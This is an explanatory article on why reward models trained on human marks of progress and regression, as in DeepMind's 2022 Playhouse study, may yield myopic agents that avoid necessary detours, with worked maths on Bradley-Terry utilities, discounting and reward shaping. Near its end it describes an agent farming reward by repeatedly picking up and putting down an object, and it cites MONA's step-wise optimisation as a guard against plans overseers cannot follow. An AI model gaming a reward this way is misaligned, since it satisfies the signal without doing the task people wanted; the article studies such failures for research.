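# Myopic agents from reward models trained on local human judgements: why long-horizon consequences may be lost

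## What reward models are and what it means for an agent to be myopic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In a board game the reward is easy to define, such as one point for a win. For most tasks in a house, an office or a conversation, nobody knows how to write such a rule, so engineers use human judgement instead. They show people samples of an agent's behaviour, record which samples those people prefer, and train a neural network to predict the preferences. That network is the reward model, and its output serves as the reward when the agent trains. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is best known from ChatGPT.

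People may judge a step by how it looks when it happens, but some steps that look like setbacks are necessary to reach the goal. If the reward model learns these judgements, the agent may learn to avoid those steps. Researchers call such an agent myopic, though they also use the word for several other things.

### A duck, a shelf and a box

Suppose an agent controls a household robot with a single gripper. The robot is holding a toy duck that its owner wants on a shelf, but a box stands in the way. The robot cannot push the box while holding the duck, so it has to set the duck on the floor, push the box aside, pick the duck up again and place it on the shelf.

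The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here means where the robot, the duck and the box are. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as opening the gripper. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. For now, a programmer writes the rewards by hand: 10 points when the duck reaches the shelf, minus 1 for putting anything on the floor, and 0 for everything else.

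What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, T is the number of steps in the run, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, the four steps that get the duck onto the shelf return −1 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 6.29. Standing in front of the box with the duck in the gripper returns 0, however long the robot stands there, so the agent does better by putting the duck down.

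The *value* of a state is the return expected from there onwards under the current policy. Suppose that halfway through training, the robot sets the duck down and then finishes the job in half of its runs, and stands still until time runs out in the other half. The value of the starting state is then the average of 6.29 and 0, or about 3.1. The *advantage* of an action is the return expected after taking it minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. Setting the duck down has an advantage of about +3.1, and standing still has one of about −3.1. Many training algorithms make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Training can therefore reinforce an action that immediately loses a point, provided the return includes the later reward.

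### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Hand-written rewards soon leave cases undecided, such as whether the duck has to stand upright, or whether it counts if it sits behind a vase or so near the edge that it will fall. A person can usually look at two results and tell which is better even if they can't state the rule, and reward models rely on that ability.

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score, its *utility* U, and that choices between items are a noisy reflection of those scores. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference in utility:

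$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose clip A shows the duck on the shelf and clip B shows it on the floor beside the shelf. If the reward model gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will prefer A. Equal utilities give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change the prediction because, as Lambert points out, only the differences matter. The utilities therefore rank one piece of behaviour against another and have no natural zero.

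The reward model is fitted to the raters' recorded choices, starting from poor guesses. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If a rater chose clip A and the network scored both clips equally, the penalty is 0.69. It would be 0.31 if the network scored A one point higher, and 1.31 if it scored B one point higher. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next comparison. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

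The network takes the images or text themselves as input, so it can score behaviour that no rater saw. Training requires this ability, since an agent soon does things that are not in the data. But the network can also apply a habit of judgement that raters showed in one kind of situation to another where it is inappropriate.

### Three things that go by the name of myopia

In the technical literature, "myopic" most often describes an agent with a low discount factor. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call an agent's objective "fully myopic" when γ = 0, because only the immediate reward then counts. Hubinger and a co-author, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call such agents "time-limited myopic" and treat them as one case of a broader class. The duck robot can fail even when γ is above zero. At γ = 0.3, the ten points for the shelf are worth only 0.27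 at the first decision, so clearing the way has a return of −0.73 and the robot does better by standing still.

How low γ must be to make an agent myopic depends on the task. If the ten points lay thirty steps away instead of three, even γ = 0.9 would make them worth only 0.42 points now, too little to make up for the lost point. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, formally defines a myopic discount factor, based on the policy that remains best as γ approaches 1, and shows that picking a high enough factor can become arbitrarily hard in long tasks with rare rewards. The length of a step matters too. Knox and Stone cite one project with γ = 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its value. They also found that designers who trained agents on live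 human reward mostly used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own earlier method used 0, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward.

A rater can be myopic too. They may see the robot put the duck on the floor and score it as a mistake because they have not noticed the box or thought about what it implies. Expertise only partly prevents this. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. If AlphaGo had depended on those players' approval of each move as it was played, it would have received a low score for that one.

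The third use concerns the training scheme. Designers can reward each step on its own and give no reward for the final result. *Process reward models* make this possible by scoring the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. According to Lambert, their labels record whether a step is correct, which is not necessarily the same as whether the model is on the right path. RLHF for language models more often gives one reward for the whole response and sets γ = 1, so nothing within the response is discounted.

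There is a stricter form of the scheme, in which later rewards also have no influence on how the agent learns earlier steps. The agent then simply takes whichever action has the highest reward now:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \, r(s, a)$$

Farquhar and colleagues note that this strict form of the training scheme is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), or to a horizon of one step. The looser form, in which each step gets a separate reward but the agent still adds the rewards up, is a distinct case.

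With that proviso, the duck shows that each kind of myopia can occur without the others:

- Low discount factor only. The robot has the hand-written rewards from above, the main payment comes at the end, and γ is 0.3. There is no rater to be short-sighted and no step-by-step scoring, yet the duck stays in the gripper.
- Short-sighted rater only. The rater sees pairs of short clips and gives one verdict on each pair. In one clip the robot has put the duck down and cleared the way to the shelf. In the other it still holds the duck and faces the box. The rater prefers the second clip, because the duck is off the floor. With γ = 1 and a single score per clip, all of the short-sightedness comes from the person.
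- Step-by-step scheme only. A rater who understands why the duck has to go down scores every step separately and gives a point for each one that brings the shelf closer within reach, including the moment when the duck touches the floor. The agent adds up these points with γ = 0.99 and does the job.

The last robot would do the job under the strict scheme too, because the score for putting the duck down already includes the rater's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues build on this with a method that optimises one step at a time and adds an "approval" term to the immediate reward. This term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, so the foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues make the optimisation short-sighted for safety, because this removes the agent's incentive to pursue multi-step plans that its overseers do not understand.

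Myopia leaves more work to the trainer. Knox and Stone write that at γ = 0 the reward can convey a policy but no wider goal, so the trainer has to micromanage. At γ = 1 a trainer could in principle reward the goal and leave the route to the agent, which could then find another way if the usual one were blocked, for example by a box in front of a shelf. A trainer who has only rewarded the familiar steps has given the robot no information about what to do in that situation.

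### The concern as a chain of four links

Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a DeepMind study of agents in a simulated playroom, raised the possibility that reward models built on people's marks of progress and regression will "create myopic agents". The short-sightedness they had in mind begins with the rater and reaches the agent through the reward model. It does not require a low discount factor. Their argument has four links:

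1. Raters judge locally. They score a step by how it looks at that moment, without weighing what it leads to.
2. Necessary detours therefore collect regression marks. A necessary detour is a step that looks like a move away from the goal but without which the agent cannot reach the goal, or can reach it only at greater cost. A regression mark is a rater's note that at this moment the agent moved away from its goal.
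3. The reward model learns to predict those marks, and gives low rewards to such steps in new situations as well.
4. The agent, trained on these rewards, avoids the detours, even where there is no other way.

In the duck example, people watch robots put things on the floor and mark this as a mistake. The reward model learns to treat an object on the floor as bad, so the robot ends up in front of the box with the duck in its gripper.

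The conclusion depends on all four steps of the argument, and any of them could be wrong. Raters may look further ahead than the argument assumes. For example, someone who has read the instruction and can see the box may mark the lowered duck as progress. Even a strictly local judgement may not count against the detour. Pushing a box away from a shelf looks useful to most people even if they don't predict what comes next, and raters who can choose which moments to mark may skip the awkward one.

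The reward model receives the whole scene, so with enough examples it can learn that a duck on the floor is bad in an empty room and acceptable next to an obstacle. But suppose every regression mark in the data was fair, because each of those robots had simply dropped something. A model trained on too few examples of obstacles may still give the same low score to a robot that puts its duck down on purpose. The problem could therefore arise even if no rater had misjudged a necessary detour, and more careful raters would not fix it unless they also saw robots with boxes in the way.

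A penalty on one step doesn't determine what the agent does either. The hand-written rewards deducted a point for putting the duck on the floor, but at γ = 0.9 the robot still put it there, because it would then earn ten points at the shelf. Likewise, whether a learned penalty deters the agent depends on the size of the penalty, the rewards the reward model assigns to the steps that follow, and how heavily those rewards are discounted.

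## The 2022 DeepMind study that raised the concern

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, raises the concern about myopic agents only in its closing discussion. The team mainly found that training an agent on human feedback worked well, and it ran no experiment on myopia. Whether myopia could have appeared in the study depends on what the raters marked and what the agent had to do.

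### A playhouse with a setter and a solver

The study took place in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house whose rooms, furniture and toys change from one episode to the next. Two players each control a virtual robot that can walk, grab and push objects, and exchange messages. One player, the *setter*, makes up tasks and questions for the other, the *solver*. Setters can ask for almost anything, and even "set a cup down near you" doesn't specify how near, so the team relied on human judgement for the reward.

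The team first recorded people in both roles, then used the recordings to train a solver by *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what the human solver did at each moment. They had already described this agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). The agent learned from nearly three years of play, cut into five-minute episodes, and succeeded in just over 70 per cent of live interactions, about three quarters of the human rate.

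Without the imitation stage, raters would have had little to judge. Google DeepMind's blog post about the project, *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), explains that untrained agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense". But imitation treats every moment as equally important, and an agent trained this way doesn't reliably take shortcuts or show more dexterity than an average human player. The team hoped reinforcement learning would give agents a sense of each action's purpose.

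People then played the setter while the imitation agent played the solver. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent, took over its robot when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. These recordings contain the agent's mistakes followed by a human's corrections.

### What the raters marked

Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside, and clicked to mark progress or regression. They left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so the reward model usually learned from one person's opinion of each episode.

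The written instructions told raters to mark a positive event when the solver completed an instruction or did "something that brings them closer to completing the instruction". They were to mark a negative event when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. The team illustrated this with the instruction to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were examples of positive events. Several of the negative examples could describe a necessary detour if the house happened to be arranged differently:

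- The solver picks up an object that isn't an orange duck. It would have to do this if a box stood in front of the shelf.
- The solver wanders into a room other than the bedroom. It would have to go there if the duck was in the playroom.
- The solver places the duck somewhere other than the shelf. With one gripper and a box in the way, it has no choice.

A careful rater could still mark all three as progress, because each would bring the solver closer to completing the instruction, while a rater who followed the examples would mark them as regressions. The team did not say which reading was right, and probably had no reason to consider the question, since in most episodes a solver that picks up the wrong object has made a mistake.

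The guidance for dialogue was more favourable to indirect steps, since the team asked raters to credit at least one kind for what it makes possible later. If the setter says to put the ball in the box and the solver asks whether that means the white ball or the red one, raters were to give the question a positive mark, even though it moves no ball closer to the box and helps only after the setter has answered.

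The raters could also have used hindsight. They scanned through an episode by moving the mouse left and right, which let them see how an attempt ended before they marked any of it. Someone who had watched the duck reach the shelf could go back and mark as progress the moment it touched the floor. The instructions did not require this, and the team did not report how often raters looked ahead, so it is unclear how local the five million judgements were.

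### Comparing moments within one episode

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between two attempts at the same task. Two Playhouse episodes are rarely comparable in this way because their rooms, conversations and tasks differ, and the team likened choosing between them to comparing apples and oranges. It considered starting two episodes from identical conditions and asking people to have the same interaction twice. But long interactions diverge even from the same start, and with a physical robot it is hard to restore the starting conditions.

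The team instead compared different moments within the same episode. The method treats a rater's positive mark between two moments as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The team called this the *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* model because it applies the usual formula for preferences to two points in time.

The network reads the episode up to a given moment, including images and dialogue, and outputs a single number, the utility U. Training goes through pairs of moments, t₁ and a later t₂, and treats each pair according to the marks between them:

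- If there are only positive marks, the penalty is −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), which falls as the later utility rises above the earlier one.
- If there are only negative marks, the two utilities swap places in the formula, and the penalty falls as the later utility drops.
- If there are no marks, the penalty is a constant times (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which keeps the utility level where nobody clicked.
- If there are marks of both kinds, training skips the pair.

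Suppose a rater gives a positive mark when the solver picks up the duck 40 seconds into an episode, and makes no other marks nearby. The network might give the episode a utility of 1 at 35 seconds and 1.5 at 45 seconds. Those utilities imply a probability of about 62 per cent that the rater prefers the later point, and training widens the gap. Training excludes comparisons that run from before a marked setback to after the recovery, which matters for detours.

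The team also created artificial mistakes. With probability 0.33 per episode, it replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode. The behaviour then almost never matched the request, which gave the network extra examples of irrelevant behaviour.

As an alternative, the team trained an *autoregressive* reward model to predict the marks themselves. At every time step, it estimated the probabilities that a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none, given the earlier marks. During the agent's training, the model sampled one of the three outcomes from these probabilities and gave a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained this way did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than those trained with the comparison method. The team did not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the autoregressive model has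 to predict the step at which a person clicked, which depends partly on reaction time, while the comparison method only has to put moments in the right order.

### From utilities to a trained agent

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Here x stands for everything seen and said in the episode so far. The agent earns a positive reward when the predicted utility rises and a negative one when it falls. In one recorded example, a setter asked for a row of yellow fruits. The reward went up when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and down when it grabbed a red one, which matched the raters' marks.

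Live practice with people would have been too slow, so the team used *setter-replay*. The simulator rebuilt the house from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't react, so if the agent asked which ball to move, it got no answer. The agent therefore could not learn from practice that a clarifying question helps later, even though raters were told to approve of such questions.

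Two other choices affect what we can conclude about myopia from the results. First, the team kept training the agent on human demonstrations throughout the reinforcement learning. If people in those recordings put one object down to deal with another, this training would have encouraged the agent to do the same, however the reward model scored it. Imitation could therefore have hidden some of the damage from a short-sighted reward.

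The second is the discount factor, which was 0.96 per step. The 2021 agent received a new image 3.75 times a second. If its successor kept that rate, a reward lost half its weight in about four and a half seconds, and one 20 seconds away counted for only about 5 per cent. This does little harm when each useful step earns its own reward. But such an agent would assign a low value to a detour that reduced its reward now and increased it half a minute later, even if the raters had judged every step wisely. If the team had seen its agent avoid detours, it would have needed further experiments to tell whether the raters or the discount factor was responsible.

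### How well it worked

The team first tested the agent on simple tasks that a program could score. In the "Position" task, the agent had to put one named object next to another. The imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled its success rate. The resulting agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

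People then judged recorded attempts at 162 harder scenarios, using a method from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). The scenarios came from episodes in which setters had tried to find requests the agent would struggle with. The agent trained on human feedback again did better than the imitation agent and finished faster. An agent trained on the program's own scores did well on the simple tasks but poorly on these scenarios, which supports the team's decision to learn the reward from people.

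In live five-minute sessions, setters rated 89 per cent of the agent's interactions as successful. The team reported this as 93 per cent of the human level in one passage and 92 per cent in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96 or 97 per cent of the time.

Finally, the team repeated the whole cycle for one task, building a tower. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. It then collected and marked another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again. The success rates come from Google DeepMind:

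| Solver | Success at building towers |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28% |
| After the first round of feedback | 57% |
| After the second round | 72% |
| Humans | 61% |

Building a tower takes several steps, but this result is weak evidence against the worry about long-term goals because each object placed on the stack visibly makes the tower taller. A rater who looks only at the present moment will therefore mostly leave the same marks as one who thinks about the finished tower. To tell the two raters apart, the task would have to include a step that looks like a setback, such as taking down a wobbly tower to start again on a wider base.

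### The limitation the team stated

The team's method depends on raters recognising progress and regression partway through a task, but the team suspected that raters would drift towards "local-in-time judgements that are easier to make". If raters misjudge a necessary detour, the agent may hesitate to take it.

The paper also noted a second weakness, which is that every mark counts equally. Raters could not record that knocking over a cup matters less than leaving with the wrong object, or that finishing the task matters more than entering the right room. A rater who thought that putting the duck down was a minor setback worth accepting to clear the shelf could only mark it as progress or regression, or leave it unmarked.

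None of the paper's experiments tests whether the agent avoids necessary detours. The team did not sort tasks by whether they needed one, nor did it compare the raters' marks on such steps with what happened afterwards. Only 11 per cent of live interactions failed, so avoiding detours can't have caused more failures than that. But most tasks were direct, so the average reveals little about the rare indirect ones.

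The tasks were also short. Setters gave about 3.5 instructions in each five-minute session, or less than a minute and a half per task, including time to decide what to ask. In the 2021 recordings of human pairs, an instruction took 39 seconds on average, and three quarters took no more than 49 seconds. The 162 harder scenarios include "Lift boat in pantry", "Build tower with tissue rolls" and "Where is the pink ball?". A few have two parts, such as placing grapes on a table and then a lemon. As worded, none of the scenarios requires a temporary setback, although an awkwardly placed chair could have made one necessary. The good results therefore don't show whether the raters were far-sighted, since short-sightedness may rarely have mattered in these tasks.

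The team called collecting judgements over long interactions the "obvious solution", and noted that feedback would then become scarce. With one judgement per episode instead of 14 marks, the same recordings would have produced about 365,000 judgements rather than 5.1 million marks, assuming each episode had a single rater.

### What DeepMind's later agents were trained on

DeepMind's next large project on agents in virtual worlds used a different source of training. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, which learned to follow short instructions by imitating human play. Its worlds included the Playhouse and several commercial video games.

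Its successor, *SIMA 2* (2025), added reinforcement learning and rewarded the agent for completing a task or answering a question correctly, no longer using marks on individual moments. The SIMA Team paired each starting situation and instruction with a program that checks the result. Under this reward alone, setting a duck on the floor doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as the duck ends up on the shelf. Some tasks had additional rewards to make the agent follow instructions more closely and respond better to control, so the scheme wasn't based purely on outcomes.

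In a separate experiment, the SIMA Team let the agent improve by practising in new worlds that had no such checking programs. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on completion and "directedness", meaning that the agent did nothing unnecessary. Gemini could in principle mistake a necessary detour for a pointless one and mark it down, but it scored the whole video, so it could take into account whether the detour had helped with the task.

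The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to make its scores match human preferences between pairs of attempts. It also had people compare attempts side by side, which the 2022 team had found impractical in open-ended play. SIMA's players typically worked on a set instruction from a saved point in a game, so two attempts could start from the same place.

SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks. The SIMA Team links this to the need for multi-step reasoning and for checking whether a goal has been met, and also lists the agent's short memory as a limitation. These difficulties are not evidence for the 2022 concern, because the agent did not learn from marks of progress and regression. DeepMind has meanwhile moved on to much longer tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), the company claims that the robot models it announced in July 2026 can automate chores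 with hundreds of steps. Chores of that length can involve far more necessary detours than a request to lift a toy boat.

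## How marks of regression make an agent avoid necessary steps: the mathematics

DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the worry about myopic agents only in words, but its loss function and reward are precise enough to calculate how large the effect could be in a simple case. Three things can count against a necessary detour. The reward model bases the size of each change in its score on how much raters agree, its training skips the comparison that would show that the detour paid off, and discounting shrinks the rewards that follow the setback. The team did not publish these calculations, but they follow from its two formulas by algebra, and other papers have since proved parts of the argument about discounting.

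Suppose the solver has to put the orange duck on the shelf, and a box stands in front of it. This time the gripper starts empty, so the solver can move the box, pick up the duck and then place it. Suppose also that over many such episodes, most raters follow the team's guidance and mark picking up the wrong object as a mistake, so 90 per cent of the marks on moving the box are negative. The marks on picking up the duck are 80 per cent positive, and the marks on placing it are 90 per cent positive. These percentages are illustrative.

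### How agreement turns into size

Take two moments with one mark between them, and let d be the later utility minus the earlier one. If a share p of the marks is positive, the average penalty during training is

$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-d)$$

The first term falls as d rises, and the second falls as d drops. The slope of the whole expression is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means

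$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the marks are split evenly between positive and negative, the difference is 0. If 80 per cent are positive, it is +1.4, and if 99 per cent are positive, it is +4.6. In the duck example, the reward model would learn −2.2 for moving the box, +1.4 for picking up the duck and +2.2 for placing it on the shelf.

This formula does not measure how much a step matters. In the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement between raters implies a small difference in quality, and agreement implies a large one. This makes sense when raters disagree because the choice is close. But they may also agree because they all respond to the same obvious cue, such as the wrong object in the gripper. Moving the box then gets a large penalty because it clearly looks like a mistake, even though it does no harm and the task depends on it.

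The penalty for moving the box cancels the reward for placing the duck, because raters agree equally strongly about both. The whole job therefore has a total reward of 1.4. An agent that picks up the duck and then stands in front of the box also gets 1.4, so it has no reason to finish, even without discounting. If 95 per cent of the marks on moving the box were negative, the penalty for that step would be 2.9, the total for the whole job would be only 0.6, and the agent would get more reward by leaving the box alone.

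If every mark on a step has the same sign, the formula has no finite answer, and training keeps widening the difference in utility. In practice, the difference stays finite because training eventually stops and because the loss also penalises any change in utility over a stretch with no marks. This penalty matters if raters often leave the awkward step unmarked. For example, if they do so in half of the episodes and the constant C in front of the squared difference is 0.1, the best value for moving the box shrinks from −2.2 to about −0.9. A rater who is unsure about a detour can therefore reduce the damage by leaving it unmarked.

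### The comparison that training leaves out

Most people would agree that a duck on the shelf is better than a duck on the floor behind a box. If 99 per cent of direct comparisons favoured the shelf, the difference in utility between the start and the end of the job would be 4.6, but the differences for the three separate steps add up to only 1.4.

But training skips most of these direct comparisons between start and finish, because the marks in between usually include both positive and negative ones. If the marks on the three steps are independent, training skips 91 per cent of the comparisons.

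The remaining 9 per cent of runs do not correct the error. All three marks are positive in 7.2 per cent of all runs and negative in 1.8 per cent, a ratio of four to one, which gives a difference of ln 4, or 1.4 again. The remaining comparisons therefore agree with the sum of the steps and add no information about whether the detour was worthwhile.

This result depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Suppose one rater in ten understands why the box has to move and marks all three steps as progress, while the other nine mark moving the box as a mistake and the other two steps as progress. The rule then skips the pairs from the nine and keeps the pairs from the tenth. Every remaining comparison favours the finished job, so training would push the final utility up and the rule would partly compensate for the short-sighted majority.

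The utilities of the two moments also remain linked when no direct comparison exists. The network gives each moment a single number, so the difference between start and finish must equal the sum of the changes in between. The penalty on unmarked changes limits how far the utility can drift between marks. In other episodes, where no box is in the way, raters may leave only positive marks between the request and the finished job, and the network can learn from those episodes to give a duck on the shelf a high utility.

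Whether it applies that lesson after a detour depends on how it generalises. Its input includes the earlier moment when the solver moved the box, so it could give the same duck on the same shelf a lower utility. The loss function doesn't rule that out.

### Why a full recovery can still cost reward

The team wrote that it used reinforcement learning to optimise the change in utility over the episode, U(x_T) − U(x₀). Under that objective, a temporary dip in utility does not lower the total reward, because the later rise cancels it. But the agent was trained with a discount factor of 0.96, so the two no longer cancel.

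Write U(t) for the utility at step t. The discounted sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(U(t+1) - U(t)\big) = \gamma^{T-1}U(T) - U(0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U(t)$$

The reward for the step that leads to a moment in the middle of the episode adds that moment's utility with weight γ^(t−1), and the reward for the next step subtracts it with weight γ^t. At γ = 1 the two cancel. When γ is below 1, the utility's net weight is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), which gives the last term.

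The weights on all the utilities after the start add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of how good the situation looks from then on, minus how good it looked at the start. At γ = 0.96, half of the weight falls on the first 17 steps. A step that makes the situation look worse for most of that time is penalised, whatever happens afterwards.

If utility falls by an amount δ and recovers completely k steps later, the loss is δ(1 − γ^k). A dip of 2.2 that lasts 20 steps produces a loss of 0.4 at γ = 0.99 and 1.2 at γ = 0.96. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper about training a program to edit mathematical summaries of the shape of data, points out that rewards for step-by-step improvement add up exactly to the total improvement only without discounting.

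In the duck example, suppose the solver moves the box now, picks up the duck after 20 steps and places it on the shelf after 40. At 3.75 steps a second, this takes less than 11 seconds.

| Discount factor | Moving the box | Picking up the duck | Placing the duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| 0.99 | −2.2 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.96 | −2.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

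Doing nothing earns 0, so at γ = 0.96 the agent does better by standing still than by completing a task it is able to complete. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.985.

A higher discount factor is not enough to make the agent take the detour, because the agent has more than two options. If it ignores the box, walks to the duck and picks it up after 20 steps, it earns about 1.1 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.4 for the whole job. The reward model's step sizes had already removed any reason to finish, and discounting makes the problem worse.

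### Rewards that make the dip cancel

There is a known way to discount future rewards without charging for temporary setbacks. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They gave each state a number called a *potential*, written Φ, and paid the agent

$$F = \gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{now})$$

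This reward differs from DeepMind's only in the γ that multiplies the next potential. With that γ, each intermediate potential appears twice in the discounted sum, with equal weight and opposite signs, so the two terms cancel at any discount factor. Over T steps the total is γ^T Φ(T) − Φ(0), however often the potential fell and rose.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split this reward into two parts. One is plain progress, Φ(next) − Φ(now), which is DeepMind's reward if U serves as the potential. The other is (γ − 1)Φ(next), a small amount added or subtracted at every step. For the duck, with utility at the start set to 0, this second part adds about 0.09 per step at γ = 0.96 while utility is at −2.2, which makes up for the time the agent spends in the dip. Finishing the job then yields about 0.3 more reward than standing still for the same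 number of steps, whereas with plain progress alone it yielded 1.2 less.

Adding a potential-based reward to a task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in a given state, shaping lowers every action's value under the best policy by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that a shaping reward of any other form can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

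Inserting γ alone would not have solved DeepMind's problem, however. The theorem concerns a reward added to another reward that already defines the task, and the Playhouse agent had no other reward. In shaping, designers usually set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. With no task reward, every run from the same start would then earn exactly −Φ(0), and the agent would have nothing to learn from. If the final utility counts instead, the agent has an incentive to end in a good state, but that incentive depends entirely on the reward model's judgement of that state. Any error in the sum of the step sizes would remain.

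*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a project on training robots to handle objects, supplies the missing task reward. It finds that using the plain increase in predicted progress as a reward creates a misalignment, so it uses a potential-based reward plus 1 point for completing the task. A necessary detour then remains worthwhile, as long as something can reliably detect completion. The Playhouse team had no program that could detect completion for open-ended requests.

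Even when the optimum is correct, an agent may also fail to find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see only nearby squares in small grid worlds. In one world, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the agent and its goal. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored the lava, much as a short-sighted rater ignores the box. The other used the length of the shortest safe path. Both left the best policy unchanged, but over ten runs per condition, only the path-based potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping and caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training.

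### A deliberate preference for unbroken progress

Some designers want their agents to avoid temporary setbacks. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained language model to estimate how much of a task an agent had completed. For each task they built a ladder of milestones from 0 to 1, and the model placed the agent's current situation on it. The reward for each step combined the result of the task with the potential-based change in the agent's position on the ladder.

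They then discounted these rewards more heavily than the potential formula requires. The formula used γ = 0.99, but they multiplied each reward by 0.99 × ρ for every step of delay, with ρ = 0.95, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues proved this with two runs that start with the same progress and end with the same potential. Over the next three steps, the potential is 1, 1, 1 in the first run and 1, 0, 1 in the second. With γ = 1, the first run earns ρ(1 − ρ) more.

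The difference is largest at ρ = 0.5 and disappears at ρ = 1. In this notation, DeepMind's scheme is the special case with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.96, because it uses the plain difference as the reward and then discounts the sum. The calculation for the duck and the proof by Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the same effect. Zhao and colleagues present it as an advantage because it lets training distinguish steady progress from a run that wastes effort and recovers.

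The scheme as a whole did raise success rates for all three language models they trained, by an average of 5.1 percentage points over training on the final result alone. They tested it in two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of school science experiments. But they used the same ρ throughout, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the preference for unbroken progress contributed to the improvement. The gain may have come from feedback on individual steps.

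Their agents were also much better protected than DeepMind's. Success earned 10 points, while the whole ladder was worth only 1. Runs lasted at most 30 actions, and success on the last one still counted for about 1.7 points at the first decision. Losing all progress on the ladder at every step in between would have subtracted about 0.7 points, so an agent confident of succeeding would accept the detour. The ladder could also help, because the language model built it from a successful demonstration and could include clearing an obstacle as a milestone.

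### Why designers can't simply ignore regressions

A designer could avoid discouraging detours by rewarding progress and not penalizing setbacks. The duck robot could then move the box without penalty, but it could also pick up the duck, put it down and pick it up again, getting a reward each time. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that do not have the potential-based form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for steps away from it, and none of the agents in their 20 runs learned the task.

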